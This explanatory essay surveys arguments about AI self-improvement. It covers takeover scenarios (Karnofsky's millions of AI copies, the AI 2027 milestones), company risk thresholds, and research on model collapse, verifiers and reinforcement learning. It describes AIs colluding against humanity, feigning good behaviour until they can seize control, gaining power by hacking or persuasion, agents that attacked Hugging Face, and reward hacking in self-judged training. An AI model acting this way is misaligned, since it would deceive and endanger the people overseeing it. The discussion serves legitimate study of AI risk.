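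Her calculation also treats a doubled rate of improvement on the index as a doubled rate of growth in effective compute, which works only if the relationship between the two stays fairly steady. A speed-up is a rate, so predicting how far a system will go also requires knowing where it started and how long the speed-up lasts.

### If human level is enough

Some writers think no improvement beyond the human level is necessary. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trains the first one can immediately run a great many copies. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second:

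$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\text{ seconds} \approx 300\text{ million years}.$$

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves.

Karnofsky took the framework for these numbers from an earlier report by Cotra and chose values for an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. The number of copies depends heavily on those values. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million instead of 300 million. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is 20 million researchers, a fifteenth of Karnofsky's total.

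Even 300 million copies would be far fewer than the eight billion people they would have to defeat. Karnofsky's conclusion is about a population of AIs roughly as large as humanity's or larger, so the copies would have to multiply. He expects them to earn money to rent more computers, and to find ways of running more copies on the same machines. Finding more efficient ways to run AI is a kind of self-improvement, though it increases the number of AIs rather than the ability of each one. His argument therefore still depends on growth in the number of AIs, but it would hold even if AI could never become much more intelligent than people.

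The argument also depends on the AIs working together against us, which Karnofsky assumes in order to ask whether they would win. He argues that competition between companies and governments would not protect us if their AIs sided with one another. Competition might protect us otherwise, since several hundred million AIs that mostly do what their different owners want are no more united than several hundred million people.

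### The milestones behind AI 2027

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a much larger improvement. It gives a progress multiplier for each of four milestones. The multiplier is the number of weeks the leading company would need, without help from any AI made after 2024, to make as much algorithmic progress as it would in one week with that help. Both cases assume that the company does not significantly increase its computing power.

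| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder on AI research, but works 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the best researcher's whole job | 25 | 19 |
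| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | |

The first multiplier is low because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but overall progress only about five times as fast, since people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

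They define "vastly better" by the gap between ordinary and excellent researchers. If the best researcher at a company is $r$ times as good as the median one, the superintelligent researcher is $r^2$ times as good as the best. For $r=4$, the AI is 16 times as good as the best person and 64 times as good as the median. Using this definition requires knowing what "four times as good at research" means.

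The central estimates in the last column add up to 118 years of work by people alone. In the forecast, all of this takes about one year because AI does more and more of the research. The 80% range for the final gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They have since replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which renames some of the milestones. The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before that point.

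None of the four milestones marks when an AI could defeat humanity. In the scenario's "race" ending, artificial superintelligence arrives in December 2027 but doesn't kill people until 2030. By then, humans have given it wide influence and let it build an economy full of robots.

### A decisive lead, and Good's higher bar

How much an AI would have to improve to provide what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control the world, depends on what everyone else has. A moderately superhuman AI might be enough if rivals had nothing comparable, but even a much better one might not be if they were only a week behind.

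Ord's argument that faster progress widens a lead also applies to the milestones in *AI 2027*. With a multiplier of 250, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to about sixty years of unaided research on algorithms. Its rivals would still reach the same point three months later, so the importance of the lead depends on what the company could do in those three months. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 but did not gain control of the world. Bostrom's scenario requires an advantage much easier to use than that monopoly, or a leader more willing to use it.

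Bostrom had in mind particular abilities, which he called cognitive superpowers. In Karnofsky's summary, they include AI research, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and developing weapons. An AI that was extremely good at AI research could build a successor that had the others. This is where Bostrom's account depends most on self-improvement. In Karnofsky's own scenario, the hundreds of millions of AI workers do not need to exceed human ability in any of these areas.

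Good set a higher standard, since his ultraintelligent machine could not have even one important intellectual weakness. *AI 2027* defines artificial superintelligence in roughly the same way but adds a formula. A dangerous system probably wouldn't need to meet either standard, because an AI could be bad at poetry or mediocre at history and still be good enough at everything that matters in a conflict.

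### Where companies draw the line

AI companies set their thresholds for extra precautions well below most of these levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, defines two such thresholds for AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

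The Critical level in that version is fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign the same fivefold speed-up to their superhuman coder, which is only the first of their four milestones. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because Kokotajlo and Lifland leave out gains from extra computing power and OpenAI measures calendar time.

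OpenAI's tests don't directly measure the quantities in these definitions, so someone at OpenAI has to judge what the scores imply about the value of an assistant. The newsletter thezvi lists the tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI released to the public after rating it High. They include finding out why an experiment failed, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips, and cutting the time needed to train a small language model.

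Anthropic measures improvement by the speed of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its models improve, referred in February 2026 to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Cotra's arithmetic shows that the second would be far easier to reach. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

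The version in force since July 2026 has two conditions, as Cotra summarises them. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that work, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. How much improvement the first condition requires depends on which years the company uses as the baseline, since a faster baseline rate is harder to double.

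Anthropic's threshold is an early warning, so crossing it does not mean that the company believes its AI could defeat humanity. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that crossing it commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals on its published safety roadmap. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This leaves open how much further a system would have to improve before the risk stopped being low.

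### Is ability the same as power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think arguments about superintelligence focus too much on an AI's capability and should focus on its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A brilliant system without access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons has much less power than a mediocre one that runs an electricity grid. On this view, a higher score or a longer task length doesn't by itself make an AI dangerous. People decide how much power to give it, and they can limit its access, monitor it and keep important decisions for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most businesses to do so, because a badly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes.

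The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could acquire power that nobody meant to give it, for example by earning money, persuading people to help it or breaking into computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did break into computers, but they didn't gain any physical power and people were able to stop them. Still, restricting an AI's environment limits its power only if the restrictions hold, which depends partly on how capable the AI is.

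Karnofsky also replies that people may give AIs control without the AIs having to break out of anything. He expects people to use AIs throughout the economy because it will be profitable, and perhaps to let them operate robots and weapons. The AIs could behave well until they had enough control to win. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that companies can choose whether to give AIs this much control, and have good reasons not to. But a company that gives its AI more freedom may get more work out of it than a cautious competitor does, and if the AI behaves well for years, people won't see mistakes that would alert them to the danger.

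Physical limits also make it harder to turn ability into power. Amodei notes that an AI working at 100 times human speed may still have to wait for physical processes. A factory takes time to build, however quickly it is designed. An AI that depends on human workers for electricity and spare parts also has a strong practical reason not to kill them, but a large enough robot workforce would remove that reason. Building more robots for an AI to control could therefore make it much more dangerous, even if its abilities didn't improve.

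## What happens when a language model is trained on its own outputs?

The simplest loop that changes a model's weights is self-training, in which the model writes text and a training program uses that text to adjust the weights. Self-training alone does not push the model to improve, and over many rounds the model usually gets worse. The loop becomes useful once a verifier removes enough of the bad answers.

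### Training on an unfiltered sample

Pretraining raises the probability that a model gives to the tokens that came next in its training text. Suppose the model wrote that text itself, and that after some phrase it gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%. In a very large sample of its own text, Paris will follow that phrase 90% of the time and Lyon 10%. The model's probabilities already match the text, so there is nothing for training to correct.

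Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, writes this as an equation. If text comes from a model with distribution $Q$, and a successor with distribution $R$ trains on it, the successor's average loss is

$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R).$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the text is, and the successor can't change it. The second measures how far the successor is from the old model, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

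Real samples are finite, which makes things worse. In 100 continuations, Lyon might appear 7 or 13 times, and the successor will learn 7% or 13%. The figure stays at 10% on average. But if Lyon is ever missing from a sample, a successor that copies the sample exactly will never produce it, and neither will any later model in the series. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. Rare gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way, even when they are harmless.

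To measure variety, Zenil uses the chance that two random draws from the model differ. If each successor copies the frequencies in a sample of size $N$, the expected variety after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)V_t.$$

With $N=100$, half the variety is lost after about 69 rounds. With a million samples, that would take about 693,000 rounds, so chance alone would take a very long time to ruin a model that trains on a lot of text. But chance would remove the rarest material much sooner, and it is only one source of error.

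### Model collapse and how to avoid it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. It identifies two sources of error besides sampling error. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training method may miss the best fit even with unlimited data. Each model learns the previous one's mistakes, so successive models lose variety and accuracy, an effect called model collapse. Rare events disappear first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

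"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. The model was trained further on Wikipedia articles, then wrote continuations of passages from them, 64 tokens at a time. The next model trained on these continuations and wrote its own, and so on for nine generations. Performance was measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles averaged 34, and later models trained without them did 20 to 28 points worse. When a random 10% of the original text was included in each round, the decline was minor.

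Given one prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a passage about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The decline was real, but the experiment doesn't show that models can't learn from generated text. A model that got 28 points worse would still score about 62, far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before it trained on any of the articles. The models that kept 10% of the real text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not account for all of their advantage. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search therefore discards unusual text even before any is lost by chance.

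Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old internet data isn't deleted when a new model comes out. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. The loss on unseen stories rose each round when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so these also came from language models, though not the ones in the experiment.

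A larger training set might have explained the difference, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the old stories with ever larger sets of purely synthetic ones. The models still got worse, only more slowly. They could analyse the same three arrangements exactly for a much simpler kind of model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the error after one round counts as 1, it grows roughly as follows:

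| Training set in each round | Growth of error over $n$ rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data only, always the same amount | $n$ | 100 |
| New synthetic data only, in growing amounts | $\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i$ | about 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | at most $\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/i^2$ | about 1.6 |

The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, for any number of rounds. Neural networks don't necessarily do as well. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept the originals, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

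Later work disagrees about how much real data is enough. Zenil shows that in an idealised case the share of real data can shrink to nothing. If each successor perfectly learns a mixture of real data and the old model's output, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of real data in round $t$, the fraction of the original error that remains is

$$\prod_{s=0}^{t-1}(1-\alpha_s).$$

The remaining error goes to zero if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of the original error remains forever if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow quickly enough to keep the noise down.

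*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that larger models are more prone to amplify model collapse and that recovery from it is nearly impossible. It also reports a proof that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

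Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided collapse if its error stays within some limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use collapse to mean that more data no longer helps. A model could easily avoid the first kind of collapse and still suffer the second, settling at a level where it gets neither worse nor better. That would reassure anyone worried about synthetic text on the internet, but the argument for an intelligence explosion needs each system to be better than the last, and keeping the old data only prevents a decline.

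### Adding a verifier

Suppose instead that the model writes several answers to each question and the training program uses only the ones that a verifier accepts. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $Q(y)$, and the verifier accepts that answer with probability $a(y)$, the accepted answers have the distribution

$$Q_{\text{kept}}(y)=\frac{Q(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_z Q(z)\,a(z)}.$$

If the verifier accepts every answer equally often, the accepted answers still have the distribution $Q$. Otherwise, a successor that copies the accepted answers perfectly will differ from the old model, and it will be right more often if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The old model still generates all the training text, but something outside it can determine which answers are kept.

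Zelikman and colleagues described an influential method of this kind, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in *STaR* (2022). It starts with questions that have known final answers but no worked solutions.

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and a final answer for each question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning if they match.
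3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the reasoning from steps 2 and 3 more likely.
5. The new model starts again at step 1.

The training in step 4 is ordinary supervised learning, as *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains. The improvement comes from the selection in step 2 and from the answer key, which also lets the model learn from questions it answered incorrectly.

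Because the program checks only the final answer, it will keep bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. A random guess passes half the time on yes-or-no questions, and once in a thousand tries if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. *STaR* reports that a lot of poor reasoning does pass when questions are easy to guess. It also found that the starting model has to do better than chance. GPT-2, a model from 2019, couldn't begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

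Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. In a common version, the model attempts one problem several times, and the training program gives each right attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0, then subtracts the average. If two attempts out of ten are right, the average is 0.2, so each right attempt scores $1-0.2=0.8$ and each wrong one scores $-0.2$. The program makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, then collects new attempts from the changed model. If all ten attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

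Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the ideal result for a fixed reward $r(y)$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. An answer that started with a probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but one in a billion is no better if the company can afford only a thousand attempts. Huang and colleagues show that filtering and retraining works well only if the starting model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. They also prove that reinforcement learning can get around this requirement if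 it deliberately explores unusual answers.

### How good does the verifier have to be?

Take a model that is right 20% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 20 are right, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 8 of the 80 wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{18}{18+8}\approx 69\%.$$

If the successor learns this mixture perfectly, it will be right 69% of the time, and a second round gives

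$$\frac{0.692\times 0.9}{0.692\times 0.9+0.308\times 0.1}\approx 95\%.$$

In terms of odds, the model starts at 1 right answer to 4 wrong ones, and each round multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.1=9$. A third round would take it past 99%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the model at 20%, however strict it is. In principle, a weak verifier can still produce a strong model, but it takes more rounds. If it accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the model reaches only 23% after one round and needs 24 rounds to pass 95%.

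The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the others. The accepted answers would still be 69% right, because the verifier rejects most of the wrong ones, but a successor trained on them would solve only the same fifth, unless it learned something from those questions that helped with the others.

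It also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose the verifier always rejects 72 of the 80 wrong answers but always accepts the other 8, because they share a flaw it can't detect. The first round goes as before, and 69% of the accepted answers are right. But every remaining error now has that flaw, so in the second round the verifier accepts all the wrong answers while still rejecting a tenth of the right ones. The share that is right falls to 67%, and by the 22nd round it is below the original 20%. Something similar may have happened in the self-play experiment in which the judge accepted more and more of the model's answers although no more of them were right.

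You can't distinguish these two cases from a verifier's error rate on a single batch. You would need to know whether the same mistakes keep getting through, ideally by checking accepted answers with a different method. Even a perfect verifier doesn't prevent the drift that removed Lyon. If it accepts two different correct proofs equally often, chance can still eliminate the rarer one.

In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues rank verifiers, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. Demonstrated improvements follow roughly the same order. This helps explain why so much of the work is on mathematics and programming, where results are much easier to check than the quality of an essay, a business plan or an idea for an experiment.

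### Can a closed loop create knowledge?

There is a more general objection to self-training, which is that a model can't get more out of itself than is already there. The usual mathematical support is the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be some unknown fact about the world, $D$ everything the model has learned from, and $Y$ whatever the model works out from $D$ without further observation. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

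$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;D).$$

If someone tosses a coin in a locked room and nothing in the training data depends on the result, the model cannot work out how the coin landed, however long it thinks.

The first version of Zenil's paper claimed to prove from this that a model must degenerate as its training data becomes entirely self-generated, and that current methods therefore could not lead to runaway self-improvement. The revised version is more careful. It accepts that the inequality is true but says it doesn't show which methods will find something useful in the data. It also says that a proof checker or the rules of a game can keep a system anchored even if nearly all its training text is synthetic. For example, a chess program can generate all its own games while the rules of chess still determine what counts as checkmate.

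The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to extract information. A large number determines its prime factors, so in the mathematical sense anyone who has the number already has that information. But finding the factors may take more computing power than anyone has. Zenil gives a simpler example, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The list determines where the 1 is, but someone who has read only half the entries may not know. They can find out by reading the other half, which adds nothing to the list.

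Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make this the basis of a different measure of information. Their main example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go to a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm fit in a short description, so the traditional measures imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think this shows that those measures are wrong for the purpose, because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules without training.

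Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Researchers can estimate it roughly by training a model on the data, plotting the loss as it falls, and taking the area between the curve and its final level. Repetitive text scores low because the model quickly learns all of it, and so does random noise, which has no structure to learn. Unlike the traditional measures, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applied it to problems that models had written for training, and found that some contained much more to learn than others. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee that what the model learns will be useful.

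Huang and colleagues suggest that a language model can improve by training on its own outputs because models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Similarly, it is easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve it. A model that picks the most likely token at every step may miss the most likely complete answer. Huang and colleagues had seven models write up to 50 answers to each question and keep the one they gave the highest overall probability. This often improved accuracy without an outside verifier, and training on the chosen answers sometimes made the improvement last.

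Sharpening trains a model on its own outputs so that it more often gives the answers it rates highest. This adds no new facts, and it only works where the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Where the model is confidently wrong, sharpening makes it wrong more consistently. Once the model regularly gives the answer it rates highest, further sharpening brings no improvement.

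Zenil thinks the hard part of a general intelligence explosion is that the verifier may have to improve too. The rules of chess can stay the same, but a system expanding into new sciences has to choose what to measure and which results to accept. If it also rewrites its own standards, something outside it must still be able to show that those standards are wrong.

AI research is in a better position than most sciences here because its experiments are computations. The code, the data and some random numbers determine the outcome of a training run, but nobody can reliably predict that outcome without doing the run. A system can find out whether a new training method works by trying it on a small model, without a laboratory or any new facts about the outside world. The data-processing inequality doesn't stop it from learning about AI this way, though every experiment uses chips and time. It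 would need other sources of information to learn how a new virus spreads or what a government is planning.

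## How much have language models gained this way, and where do the gains stop?

Language models get better by training on their own work when people supply the problems and a reliable verifier checks the answers, though most of the gain tends to come early. When a model judges its own work, its scores often rise for a while and then fall.

Researchers also disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on new abilities at some point, because a process that only added reliability would stop improving the model once it always did as well as it used to do on its best attempts.

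### A few rounds of checked answers

Most early experiments used models with no more than 7 billion weights. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the approach would work on a larger scale, using Google's PaLM 2 models. Its method, ReST-EM, works much like the Self-Taught Reasoner, but it never shows the model the right answer to a problem it got wrong. In early trials, showing the answer had produced many solutions that reached the right result by bad reasoning.

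In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems from the APPS dataset. A separate checking program compared the solutions with the known answers or ran the code on test cases. The model then trained on the correct solutions, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems wouldn't crowd out hard ones.

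On new MATH problems, the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, where the experiment ended. Singh and colleagues report a total gain of 6.34 percentage points, mostly from the first round. On APPS, the same model gained 6.4 points, again mostly in the first round, and further rounds made the results worse. Scores on the training problems kept climbing, so the model was probably learning those particular problems instead of getting better at coding. APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH, which may be why the extra rounds did more harm there.

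Training in three rounds worked slightly better than training in one big round. Singh and colleagues had the starting model write three times as many solutions per MATH problem and trained it once. It scored 40.3%, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds, so working in rounds added 1.6 points for roughly the same number of solutions.

Even that benefit came from training on better solutions, not from weights that kept improving, because each round of ReST-EM starts again from the original model. When Singh and colleagues continued training from the previous round's weights instead, the model did about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval, a different coding test.

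On about 5,000 MATH questions, with one solution per question, training the model on its own solutions worked better than training it on human ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written. But a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions.

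The gains may have levelled off so soon because there were too few problems to train on. AI companies now use reinforcement learning on much larger collections of problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models as leading examples. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into a formal language, so that every attempt could be checked automatically by a proof checker.

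But more training can also make a model worse, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin in which a model learned to code by reinforcement learning, with its programs checked by tests. Over a series of training runs, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Two common ways of keeping a model close to its earlier weights or behaviour did not prevent this.

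### More reliable or more able?

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a hundred attempts, and after training it solves the problem nine times out of ten. This is a big practical improvement, but the model could already find the solution. To tell the two kinds of gain apart, researchers give both models many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt at a problem is $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

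$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p=1\%$ on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 1% and pass@256 is 92%. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has mostly made the model more reliable. If pass@256 rises too, the model can find solutions that it previously couldn't find within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 and started a lasting dispute. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), they found that reinforcement learning often raised pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt. When both models had many attempts, the base model (the model before this training) caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it.

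*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pass@k inversion and traces it to problems that the base model solves only rarely. For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Training might produce a model that solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 would rise to 54%, making the model far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but pass@256 would fall to 60%.

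This can happen because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a batch will fail 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights, which can make the rare solution even rarer.

Cai and colleagues tested ordinary reinforcement learning on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using mathematics problems. Pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points. Two of their three tests came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest with 30 questions a year, so one question is worth more than three points. The drop is too small to count as a loss, but it isn't the growth in ability that an intelligence explosion would need.

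They then tried three rounds of a different approach. In each round, they gave the model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what it could do. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, ten that the model had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it hadn't solved at all. The model trained on these solutions before going back to reinforcement learning. Its final pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base model's. Worked solutions to a few well-chosen problems were enough to restart learning, but they came from the teacher, so this is hardly a case of a model improving itself.

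Other results suggest that a model can learn to solve new problems without a teacher. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that ReST-EM improved PaLM 2's results for every number of attempts they tested, though the gain was usually largest with a single attempt. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. The range of problems its model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike those in its training, but levelled off on others.

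*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how this could happen. Reinforcement learning improves the model at smaller tasks it can already do, and these combine into chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is

$$0.5^{20}\approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

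If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the chance of completing the proof becomes $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The model can now solve a problem that the base model would almost certainly have failed to solve in 256 attempts, or even in 10,000, because it has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

I̶n this example, the two sides of the dispute are describing the same change.

 

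Pass@k also has weaknesses as a test of ability. A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is one in 10,000, it will fail all 256 attempts about 97% of the time. A model can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some studies therefore check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and Cai and colleagues note that these studies tend to give a more favourable picture of reinforcement learning.

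The 2026 work narrows the dispute without settling it. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems mostly to make models more reliable, and it can make them lose some of their rarer solutions. Longer training can do more when a model already succeeds at parts of a problem. These experiments mostly used models far smaller than the ones leading companies now train, and those larger models may succeed at parts of many more problems.

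### When the model is its own verifier

The experiments so far relied on an answer key or a set of tests. A model that could verify its own work would need neither. Huang and colleagues pointed out that models are often better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap (Song and colleagues, 2024, cited in He and colleagues). A model can benefit from judging its own answers only while this gap lasts.

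The simplest way for a model to judge its own answers is to answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards that answer. He et al. prove that if the most common answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. This is the sharpening that Huang et al. described. The gains stop when the model is right on exactly those training problems where its most common answer was right at the start.

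Results from PaLM 2 suggest how high that ceiling might be. Taking the most common of 64 answers gave the original model a score of 44.02% on MATH. After three rounds of training with an answer key, the model scored less, 41.9%, with a single answer, but used 1/64 of the computation per question. Taking the trained model's most common answer raised its score to 48.82%, so training with the key had done more than teach it to give the original model's most common answer.

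He and colleagues tested voting on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it worked at least as well as training with the answer key. Then the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another, but fewer of them were right. Changing the settings delayed the collapse but almost never prevented it, and even the most stable version broke down after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

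This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. The reward was for agreement, and a model's answers can all match and still be wrong. Other rewards based on the model's confidence failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total probability. When the reward was average confidence per token, it repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

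To examine individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases it became more confident in the answer it was already most likely to give, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Training on wrong answers sometimes helped with other questions. When he and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was almost always wrong, its scores on two separate mathematics tests still went up. They think that becoming more decisive helped on questions where the model already leaned towards the right answer. Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't lead to collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. The small sets also changed the model's general behaviour much less.

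Training without an answer key worked best on models that already knew a good deal of mathematics. A Llama model with 8 billion weights broke down within 40 steps. A Qwen model had already had extra training on worked solutions, and its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that a model's existing grasp of logic largely determined whether this kind of training succeeded.

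Self-judging works better when checking is a separate and easier task. In a puzzle called Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. Checking that $3\times5+9$ works is easier than finding it. He et al. had models solve 4,000 such puzzles and check their own solutions. The checks became less accurate around training step 200, as training favoured wrong solutions that passed them, but then recovered. For a small Qwen3 model already trained to follow instructions, accuracy on new puzzles rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, without the collapse seen with voting. The version without that earlier training improved with one wording of the checking instructions but not with another.

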